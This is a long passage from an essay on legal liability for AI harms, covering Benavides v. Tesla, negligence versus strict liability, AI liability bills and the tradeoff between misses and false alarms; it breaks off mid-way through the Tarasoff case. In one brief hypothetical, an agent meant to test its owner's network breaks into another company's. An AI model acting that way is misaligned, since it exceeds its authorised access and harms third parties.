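Contracts cannot take away the woman's claim, because she signed none of them and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Contracts between the companies determine which of them ends up paying, and the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way businesses allocate AI risk among themselves.

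A&O Shearman describes application developers and deployers as a "squeezed middle". Suppose the Trust will buy the software only if the small company promises to cover claims of up to £5 million. The model developer sells access on standard terms that cap its liability at £100,000. If the faulty update leads to ten awards of £300,000 each, the company owes the Trust £3 million and can recover at most £100,000 from the model developer. It must pay the other £2.9 million itself, although the fault began in a model it neither built nor controlled.

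The company could refuse to give the promise, but the Trust might then buy from a rival. It could buy insurance if an insurer will cover a model that somebody else can change overnight. If the company goes bankrupt, the Trust would have to pay, so a generous promise from a small supplier may be worth little. A more useful contract term would let the company keep the old version of the model until it had tested the new one. This would reduce the risk itself, and a model developer might accept it more readily than unlimited liability.

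A court could reasonably hold the company responsible for putting an untested update into a hospital. But the developer that changed the model has little financial reason to find out how the change affected results on brain scans if it can lose no more than £100,000.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

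Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. They claimed that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate, so this was a product liability case, not an ordinary negligence case. But one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether Tesla left out a worthwhile precaution.

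In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million. Of that, $59 million was for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most such cases, so Tesla did not owe McGee's share of about $86.4 million, and the claimants will get only their settlement with him towards that share.

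The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to $242.6 million. That is almost twice the whole compensatory award, although the jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the harm.

McGee might have collected nothing if he had been the one injured. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing, and that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. A manufacturer can therefore owe millions or nothing for the same design fault, depending on who was hurt.

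The claimants argued that the car should have had three more features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Some of the evidence for them was strong. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that the owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued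 with Autopilot. Tesla had records of all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. The claimants' experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

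*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed in support of Tesla, argues that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane would make cars brake more often for dangers that were not there, and the car behind might then hit them. The groups also argue that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had left out driver assistance altogether, which they see as a bad lesson for manufacturers.

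Phantom braking is a serious objection to one of the three features but has little bearing on the other two. Tesla could also have stopped drivers from clearing a strikeout by shifting into Park and back, which would mainly have inconvenienced drivers the system had already flagged as inattentive. Causation is a harder problem for the claimants. A driver without Autopilot can still drop his phone, although he may be less willing to look for it if he knows nothing else is steering.

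The jury set the 33% figure without a formula and did not have to explain why it chose that number over 20% or 50%, even though each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensatory damages.

Stempel (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

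Part of the appeal concerns whether apportioning fault also lowers the cap on punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it is about $127.7 million, and the punitive award exceeds it. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber objects that under her approach, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages. It cites a tobacco case, *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the reduced compensatory figure. The best argument for the judge's approach is that a company's conduct is no less blameworthy because someone else was also careless, but *Coates* gives Tesla a good chance of reducing the award.

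### When the user cannot see the error

McGee could have avoided the crash by looking up, since the junction was clearly visible for at least 1,000 feet, but the radiologist who agrees with faulty software may have looked carefully and still missed the error. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) mainly discusses tools like hers, which advise a person who then makes the decision.

Selbst argues that many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot. A user who disagrees with the software therefore often cannot tell whether it has made a mistake or noticed something she missed. If users cannot foresee the software's errors, courts will tend to find that they took reasonable care, and injured people will regularly lose their cases. AI could reduce the total number of injuries and still leave the people it does injure without compensation. Selbst thinks the law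 may have to require at least that AI be interpretable and transparent, or that other forms of regulation may work better.

Courts could also make the opposite mistake and blame a user who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A hospital that requires a radiologist to approve every AI result may make her easier to sue without making patients safer.

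The hospital can test whether the radiologist catches bleeds the AI missed by mixing scans with known bleeds into the cleared pile and counting how many she finds. In the earlier example of 10,000 brain scans, setting B cleared 8,634 scans, 10 of which showed a bleed. At $15 a scan, having her check them all costs about $129,500. If a miss is valued at $100,000, the review is worthwhile only if she catches at least two of the ten, even before counting any false alarms she adds. If she finds none of the known bleeds in the test, the hospital should not count her approval as a safeguard, and a court should hesitate to blame her for giving it.

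That test is part of a broader reply to Selbst. A radiologist sees one scan at a time, but the hospital and its suppliers see thousands, so they can detect failures that she cannot. Clyde & Co says a Trust must deploy only appropriate tools and train its clinicians adequately. A court can ask whether the Trust did so, and whether it monitored the results, without deciding that anyone should have seen this particular bleed.

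Monitoring alone would probably not have saved the woman with the headache. Suppose her hospital scanned 10,000 patients a year and missed 10 bleeds, and the update doubled the miss rate. In six weeks the hospital would expect about two misses instead of one, a difference too small to tell from bad luck. Testing the new version on 200 stored scans with known bleeds would have shown the problem on the first day, with about 20 misses instead of 10. The small company could have run that test once for all its customers, so it is the most natural party to blame. The Trust comes next if it could have run the test itself or asked to see the results.

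Selbst's argument remains strong where no reasonable test would have revealed the error. It is also stronger for a small clinic that lacks the staff and scans to test software and has to trust its supplier. Training helps only partly, because it can tell a radiologist where the software is weak but can't teach her to see a bleed that is invisible to people.

### Two proposals to move the burden

Two American proposals would settle some of these questions by statute, in opposite ways. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would put more liability on the developers of the most powerful models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals use their products.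 Congress has not passed it.

The model bill would treat a powerful general-purpose model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If a defect in the model caused harm, its developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable to the extent that each was a proximate cause. They could then claim contribution from each other, based partly on who made the decisions behind the defect and who knew about the risks. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, but routine fine-tuning would not count.

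Under this bill, contracts could not require the small company to indemnify the model developer, and the £100,000 cap would probably be void too. The bill also addresses the crumple zone by requiring courts to consider whether people could use the model's controls in realistic conditions, so a developer could not rely on a human check that nobody had time to perform. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw an inference against it if they were missing.

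The bill defines a "deployer" to include any person who "uses" the model, so the radiologist herself could be jointly liable for the whole award if a court found that she contributed to the harm. The bill excludes software built for a single task, so two hospitals that miss the same bleed for the same reason could have different rights against their suppliers. It also leaves existing law to decide what counts as a defect, so it does not determine how many misses are acceptable.

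Lummis's bill would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses it for a client. The developer would have to publish and maintain documents about how the model works and tell professionals about its known failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Supporters argue that professionals have the training to judge a tool's advice and already carry insurance, and that developers will share more information if doing so protects them.

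That argument assumes that the professional can detect the error. If she can't, and therefore acted reasonably, she is not liable and the developer is immune. An American patient in the same position would recover nothing unless the hospital itself had been careless. The bill would write into law the gap in compensation that worries Selbst. It would also protect a company that carelessly skipped a test, as long as the company was not reckless.

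Selbst also has a worry about moving liability the other way. If manufacturers pay for every error, professionals could escape their own duties of care "by buying a fancier computer". The Future of Life Institute's bill largely avoids this, because it keeps deployers liable alongside developers and leaves ordinary negligence claims in place. (Whether liability without fault would give developers better reasons to make AI safe is a separate argument.)

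The most useful part of Lummis's bill is the duty to disclose known failures, which does not depend on immunity. If a developer tells hospitals that its software misses thin bleeds, a hospital that ignores the warning should bear a larger share of the damages under ordinary apportionment. If the developer knew about the problem and did not disclose it, the developer should bear most of the damages.

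## Does negligence or strict liability give developers better reasons to make AI safe?

Under negligence, a company pays for harm its product causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The prospect of paying gives companies a financial reason to look for dangers before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes. Supporters of strict liability usually argue from this incentive, but negligence creates it too. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the two rules can produce exactly the same precautions, though they lead to different amounts of risky activity.

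### The same precautions, a different launch decision

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI product and can spend nothing, $3m or $7m on making it safe. (All the figures are invented.)

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12m | $12m | $12m | $6m |
| $3m | $6m | $9m | $9m | $3m |
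| $7m | $4m | $11m | $11m | $7m |

Society does best when the developer spends $3m. Under strict liability, the developer bears the whole cost to society, so spending $3m is also best for the developer. Under negligence, a court that applies the Hand formula correctly will require the first $3m, which prevents $6m of harm, but not the next $4m, which prevents only $2m. A developer that spent nothing would owe at least the $6m that reasonable care would have prevented, or the full $12m in Shavell's model, so it spends $3m under this rule as well.

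Under strict liability the developer compensates the victims for the remaining $6m of harm, while under negligence the victims bear that loss because nobody was careless.

That affects whether the developer launches the product. If the product is worth $5m to the developer before any of these costs, the developer makes a $2m profit under negligence, so it launches. The product then costs society $9m but is worth only $5m. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $4m, so it drops the product.

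Negligence fails to control what Shavell calls the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. A court could in principle treat not launching a product as one more precaution and apply the Hand formula to it. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, uses car trips and pets to explain why courts don't do this. To decide whether a driver should have stayed at home, a judge would have to know how much the trip was worth to the driver. The Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* was similarly unwilling to call the release of ChatGPT careless in itself. Courts can consider whether a chatbot needed a better filter, but rarely whether the company should have offered it to ten million more people.

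### Choosing a riskier kind of product

Weil adds a category he calls mode, which falls between care and activity level. A careful driver can choose a compact car or a heavy SUV, and the SUV is more likely to kill a pedestrian it hits. An AI developer faces a similar choice between an assistant that drafts a payment for the user to approve and an agent that sends the money itself.

The Hand formula requires more precaution in the riskier mode, since there is more harm to prevent. How much more depends on how quickly precautions reduce the risk. In one of Weil's examples, each further $100 of precaution helps less than the last. An accident that would do about $1,293 of damage justifies $300 of precautions, which leave victims with $646 of expected harm. One that would do $6,795 justifies $1,000 of precautions, which leave victims with $2,049 of expected harm. Moving to the riskier mode therefore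 costs the injurer an extra $700 and the victims about $1,400. Anyone who values the move at more than $700 will make it, even though its total cost is about $2,100.

If instead each $100 removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, the harm left with victims stays constant and the Hand formula works well for choosing the mode. Nobody knows which pattern fits AI agents, but I see little reason to expect this one, because an agent can fail in ways that testing only partly reveals.

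Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Weil borrows an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel in which a factory can prevent its pollution with a $120 smokestack. At low output the pollution does $110 of harm, so the law doesn't require the smokestack, and the factory earns $1,000. At high output the harm is $130, so the law does require it, and the factory earns $1,100 less $120, or $980. The factory therefore keeps output low, although society would be $90 better off with high output and a smokestack. A developer might likewise keep a product in limited release to avoid an expensive safeguard, leaving the early users unprotected.

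### What happens when courts make mistakes

So far we have assumed that courts set the standard perfectly. In another of Weil's examples, a $900 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury, so it prevents $1,000 of expected harm and is worth taking. Under negligence, a self-interested company will take it only if it expects a more than 90% chance of being held liable if it skips the precaution and the injury occurs. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to be that accurate.

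The developer in the table has more margin, because the $3m it would spend on care prevents twice that amount of harm. It will still take care if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above 50%. The chance may be lower than that for a claim about a large AI model, because the claimant has to find an expert who can identify the missing precaution.

Courts' mistakes can also lead companies to take too much care, or at least to spend too much on looking careful. Suppose the developer has spent its $3m but still sees a 25% chance that a court will wrongly make it pay the remaining $6m. If $1m of extra paperwork would reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would save $1.2m in expected damages, so it would buy the paperwork even though it makes nobody safer. Under strict liability, the developer would have no reason to buy it, because it would owe the damages either way.

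Strict liability also makes it less risky for developers to write down a tradeoff. A claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less use for a memo like Ford's, except to seek punitive damages.

Neither rule gives developers much reason to make AI safe if victims don't sue. Under either rule in the example, a developer saves money by spending nothing on safety if it expects to pay for less than half of the harm it is liable for. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, because claimants avoid the expense of proving carelessness, but they must still prove that the AI caused the harm. The example also assumes that the developer can afford the damages, which it could not after a catastrophe.

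### Who pays for alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Suppose they develop a method that would cost the developer $1m on top of the $3m it already spends, and would cut the remaining harm from $6m to $2m. Society would be better off if the developer used it, because it would prevent $4m of harm for $1m.

| | Developer's cost with old methods | Developer's cost with new method |
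|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $9m | $6m |
| Negligence, before courts require the method | $3m | $4m |
| Negligence, after courts require the method | $7m | $4m |

Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to adopt the method immediately. Under negligence, the developer loses $1m by adopting it until courts begin to treat it as part of reasonable care. After that, a developer that doesn't use the method owes damages for the $4m of harm it would have prevented. If these figures recur every year and courts take three years to start requiring the method, victims suffer $12m of avoidable harm in the meantime.

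It is uncertain how long courts would take to require a new safety method. Choi would not require anyone to adopt cutting-edge research until it was well established, and AI moves so quickly that a better method might have replaced it by then. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests courts could act sooner, since the court there faulted tug owners for not providing radios when only one line had done so.

That case creates a problem of its own for research. A developer that invents the method and shows that it works has given claimants the evidence they need to demand it from everybody, the inventor included. If it keeps quiet, or never does the research, its costs stay at $3m. A claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have done the research, but she would have to prove what a project nobody ran would have found. (An inventor that could license the method might still profit, because each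 rival would pay up to $3m for it once courts required it. Researchers publish a lot of alignment work freely, so this reward is often missing.)

Strict liability doesn't give developers enough reason to fund all the research that society needs either. Suppose the method doesn't exist yet, and a $2m project has an even chance of producing it. A developer that would save $3m if the project succeeded expects to save only $1.5m, so it doesn't start. Five similar developers would together expect to save $7.5m, which is more than the project costs, but if the result will be public, each would rather one of the others paid. Joint laboratories or public money could fund the project, and liability would at least give companies a reason to contribute.

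Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes another option, a "carrot" of immunity for companies that take measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This could make companies more open, but it would share the weakness of negligence, because a company that had met the conditions would gain nothing in court by going beyond them.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher product liability costs were associated with more research and development in American manufacturing when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that when states limited the liability of health-care providers, inventors patented fewer medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that prevented mistakes.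 But they later found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the suppliers of polymers used in them faced a surge in liability risk. The developer of a general-purpose model might likewise refuse to serve small medical companies. None of these studies measured safety research specifically, so they support the direction of the effect in the example more than its size.

### What negligence gets right

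Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care does not have to pay for an accident. Many people find this fairer, and it could save a careful small company from being ruined by a single accident. Under strict liability, insurance would help such a company if insurers can estimate the risk of a new kind of system.

A second argument, that users take more care if they can't count on compensation, loses force because strict liability can keep the defence of contributory negligence. Weil notes that even Richard Posner, a leading defender of the Hand formula, accepted that users would then have the same reasons to be careful as under negligence. But users still choose how much to use a system. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty medical questions instead of five takes ten times the risk, however careful she is with each answer. If the developer must cover her losses and charges everyone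 the same subscription, users who ask fewer questions help pay for those losses.

The best argument for negligence concerns products that benefit people who never pay for them. If the product in the first example also brought the public $8m of benefits, perhaps by catching infections before they spread, it would be worth $13m and cost $9m, so society would be better off with it. The developer would still receive only $5m. It would drop the product under strict liability but launch it under negligence.

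This is a reason to support such products, though not necessarily through negligence law. The hidden subsidy in the example equals the $6m of harm that victims bear and does not depend on the $8m of benefits, so an equally useful product that harmed nobody would receive no subsidy. A government that wants the benefits could pay for them directly and let victims be compensated, although governments often don't.

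Applying strict liability to AI alone can also favour a more dangerous alternative. In the earlier invented example, human drivers caused 4 injuries per million miles and AI systems averaged 1. If the human drivers were negligent in a fifth of their accidents, they would owe damages for 0.8 injuries per million miles, while AI developers would owe damages for 1, even though their systems injured a quarter as many people. Holding human drivers strictly liable too would remove the distortion, but no legislature seems likely to do that to promote robotaxis.

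### Customers and bystanders

Weil favors different rules for harm to people who deal with the injurer voluntarily, such as customers and employees, and for harm to third parties. A customer who knows that a product is risky will pay less for it or buy something else, so the seller loses money on the risk even without a lawsuit. The Hand formula is a useful backstop to that market pressure. A pedestrian, however, can't bargain with the company that owns a passing robotaxi, and under negligence the company can impose every reasonable risk on her without compensating her.

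The argument about customers depends on what they know. If they know nothing about the risk, Weil finds that only strict liability gives sellers the right incentives. If they know how risky a type of product is but not which brand is safer, they will buy about the right amount, but each seller will invest little in safety beyond what courts require. People who use chatbots are probably in one of these positions. A large hospital that tests software on its own scans is close to the informed customer of economic theory, but the patient who is harmed when the software misses something is not. Her position seems closer to the pedestrian's unless the hospital has measured the errors and is held responsible for them.

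Weil would not impose full strict liability for harm to third parties, because victims also affect the risk. Where neither side was negligent, his rule of "comparative causal responsibility" would divide the loss according to which of them was better placed to reduce the risk, for example by travelling less or choosing a safer mode of travel. The apportionment in *Benavides v. Tesla* differs because it divided fault, while Weil's rule would apply when nobody was at fault. Under his proposal, a court might put most of the loss on an SUV driver who hit a pedestrian at a busy city crossing, but less on the driver if the pedestrian had been walking on the shoulder of a highway.

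Even a partial share of liability would change the developer's decisions. If it had to pay more than a quarter of the remaining harm, the new alignment method would be worth its cost. If it had to pay more than a third, it would not launch the $5m product. Judges would have to set the shares by rough judgment, as the *Benavides* jury did, but in this example the incentives would hold despite large errors. I find partial liability more convincing than either pure rule for robotaxis and for agents that can damage strangers' property. It is less useful for harm to a chatbot's own users, whose losses often depend on how they used it.

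### American product liability

In American law, liability for a product's design comes close to negligence, though lawyers often describe product liability as strict. Historically, an injured person could usually sue only the seller she had a contract with. New York's highest court largely abandoned that rule for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a car's defective wheel injured its owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Rothstein and Coleman write in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (2022) that by the 1950s and 1960s, courts wanted a stricter standard than negligence, partly because manufacturers were in the best position to absorb and spread the losses.

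Liability is truly strict when an item leaves the factory different from its design, such as a cracked bottle. This seldom applies to software, because every copy is normally the same. To judge a design, many courts use a risk-utility test. In Rothstein and Coleman's example, a jury weighs the injuries from a lawnmower without a safety guard against its lower price, lighter weight and better handling. A jury that applied this test to the AI product in the table would find the $3m design acceptable, and the victims would again bear the remaining $6m.

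Many critics conclude that the test is just negligence under another name. Rothstein and Coleman disagree, and set out five possible standards that keep the balancing but are stricter than negligence. In some courts, the test differs from negligence because it uses hindsight. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of Oregon asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would have sold the machine if it had known of the danger that later injured someone. If a chatbot deepened delusions in a few vulnerable users and nobody could have foreseen it, the developer wouldn't be negligent but could still lose under the Oregon test. This gives developers a reason to search for failures that nobody has thought of yet. The American Law Institute's later restatement counts only foreseeable risks in design cases, which removes most of that incentive.

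Courts have also had to decide whether AI is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court in *Garcia*, the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, let a product liability claim go ahead. It adds that product liability law assumes a fixed design, while an AI system can change after release.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by statute. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Congress does not appear to have passed it. Claimants would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the text on congress.wiki makes an exception for a design that is "manifestly unreasonable". This exception could affect activity levels, because a court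 could find a product defective if it should never have gone on sale, even if nobody could have built it better. The word "manifestly" suggests that a product worth $5m and costing $9m might not qualify for the exception.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct. That would compensate more people, but it can't make a developer more careful about a product it has already released.

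### The EU's new directive

EU law moves further from negligence. Its new directive on defective products (Directive 2024/2853) covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning, among other things.

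In the last section's example, an untested update made brain-scan software worse at finding thin bleeds. If that had happened at a hospital in Lyon under the new directive, the patient would have less to prove than in an English negligence claim. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the original sale, because it controlled the update. The court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, as English courts already can in negligence claims. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, and the patient showed that a defect was likely, the court could presume one. England's strict liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act, probably doesn't cover such software.

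The directive still doesn't require a manufacturer to pay for every error. Nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses a bleed, so a court must decide how many misses are too many, and the directive sets no number. It doesn't mention the Hand formula, but a judge will struggle to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect without considering how much was achievable and what it would have cost.

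A manufacturer also has a defence, which member states may restrict, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the industry usually knew. A published alignment technique that exposes a hidden fault could therefore defeat the defence well before the technique became common practice. This gives developers a reason to keep up with research earlier than negligence would. Because of the defence, victims of a defect that nobody could have found will often go uncompensated, as they would under negligence.

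In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants who had to prove fault, as in negligence cases. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside product liability, such as one by a job applicant rejected by biased software, still depend on each country's own rules.

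### Proposals for American law

The American Law Institute began work in October 2024 on principles for AI liability, which courts would be free to ignore. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says the principles will be "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines", so a general move to strict liability seems unlikely. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the project. Participants include Choi, Sharma and Diamantis, along with judges, lawyers who sue companies, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These AI companies know the technology but also have a lot of money at stake in the result.

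Congress has shown more interest in third parties harmed by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued that liability would give companies more incentive to stop cyberattacks by rogue agents. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state bill that would impose strict liability without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophic harm.

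The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest among the main federal proposals, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and then a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among the strongest so far. States could still adopt stronger protections. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

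This is close to Weil's distinction between customers and bystanders. Suppose an agent meant to test its owner's network breaks into another company's. The second company never agreed to the risk and could do little about it. Making the developer pay without proof of carelessness would give it a reason to adopt better alignment methods as soon as they worked, and to hold back an agent whose risks exceeded its value.

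The words "unintended" and "action" will be harder to apply elsewhere. A developer doesn't intend its software to miss bleeds, but it may have deliberately accepted a setting that misses 5% of them. Failing to flag a bleed on a scan is also hardly an action against anyone. A robotaxi that brakes too late for a pedestrian raises the same question. If the rule covers errors like these, it replaces negligence for much of AI. If it covers only systems that act outside their instructions, courts will keep using reasonable care to judge the ordinary tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

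## Can liability push AI systems towards the wrong kind of error?

When a court judges the tradeoff between misses and false alarms, the person suing has usually suffered a miss. If software misses a woman's brain bleed, she may never work again, so she has good reason to sue. A healthy patient called back for a needless scan loses a day's pay and a night's sleep. Someone who asks a chatbot a harmless question and gets a refusal usually looks elsewhere. Hardly any of these small losses is worth a lawsuit, even though together they can exceed the harm from misses.

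### Paying for only one kind of error

In the earlier example of 10,000 brain scans, suppose each false alarm costs $2,000, of which the hospital bears $200 and the patient $1,800.

| Setting | Harm from misses | Cost of false alarms | Total cost | Misses plus the hospital's own $200 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000,000 | $980,000 | $2,980,000 | $2,098,000 |
| B | $1,000,000 | $2,352,000 | $3,352,000 | $1,235,200 |
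| C | $800,000 | $5,880,000 | $6,680,000 | $1,388,000 |

Setting A has the lowest total cost. But a defendant that paid for every miss and no false alarms would choose C, which cuts its bill from $2m to $0.8m but more than doubles the total. A hospital that also bears its own $200 cost per false alarm would choose B. The software's developer directly bears none of the $2,000 cost per false alarm, so it has the most reason to recommend C, at least until hospitals tire of the alarms.

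Negligence law need not have this effect, because a court that counts everyone's costs will accept A. Liability pushes a system away from A when it is strict but in practice reaches only misses, when hindsight sways jurors, or when courts ignore the patient's $1,800, as Perry found American courts nearly always do with such costs.

Under strict liability, the effect depends on how much more often people harmed by one kind of error claim than people harmed by the other. If one in five people harmed by each kind of error claimed, the defendant would pay a fifth of every total and still prefer A. If one in five patients with a missed bleed claimed but only one in 500 patients with a false alarm did, the defendant would treat a miss as 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 50 times, and would choose C.

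Customers often push the other way, towards fewer refusals. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users, so its developer already has some reason to avoid false alarms. If this pressure has made the chatbot's threshold too permissive, liability for misses could correct it.

### Doctors who fear a lawsuit

Medicine has long experience of this problem. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes defensive medicine as departing from good practice solely to avoid complaints and lawsuits. A doctor may order unnecessary tests or turn away high-risk patients.

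In a 2003 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields with high liability risk said they practised defensively. Doctors may exaggerate in such surveys, since those who dislike lawsuits have a reason to blame them, but two studies of actual spending also suggest that liability leads to defensive medicine. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that state laws limiting malpractice liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5–9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. Immunity seemed to reduce inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

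The evidence on decision thresholds is weaker. In a 2005 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, more than half of the radiologists who read mammograms said that fear of malpractice claims led them to recommend more biopsies. Yet those who worried more, or had been sued, did not call back noticeably more women or raise more false alarms than their colleagues. The radiologists may all have lowered their thresholds already, or they may have misjudged their own behaviour.

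Nobody appears to have measured whether lawsuits have changed the thresholds of AI systems. Wei and colleagues offer a theoretical model of the doctor who uses one. Let p be the probability that the software is right. The doctor loses L if she overrules it when it was right, and S if she follows it when it was wrong. Following it costs her (1 − p) × S on average and overruling it costs p × L, so she does better to follow it whenever

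p > S / (S + L)

If she would bear the full loss either way, she gains by following the software only if it is right more than half the time. If its manufacturer would bear three-quarters of the blame for a wrong answer, S is a quarter of L, and she gains by following software that is right only 21% of the time.

The model treats misses and false alarms alike. Suppose instead that patients sue only over misses. The doctor then follows every flag the software raises, because she won't be sued if the flag is wrong. When the software clears a scan, she orders another test if she has any doubt, because she won't be sued over an unnecessary test either. Mock jurors also sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag, which gives her another reason to follow flags.

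### Tarasoff's warning

Psychotherapists have faced a similar choice. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered what duty therapists owe to someone a patient may attack.

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, became obsessed with Tatiana Tarasoff after she told him she was not interested in a relationship. In August 1969 he told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar for psychiatric observation. The officers picked him up but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then ordered no further action to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents,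 and on 27 October Poddar went to her home and killed her.

Moore had predicted the danger correctly, but others had overruled him. Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. The trial court dismissed the case because the therapists' patient was Poddar, not Tarasoff, and American law does not normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence.

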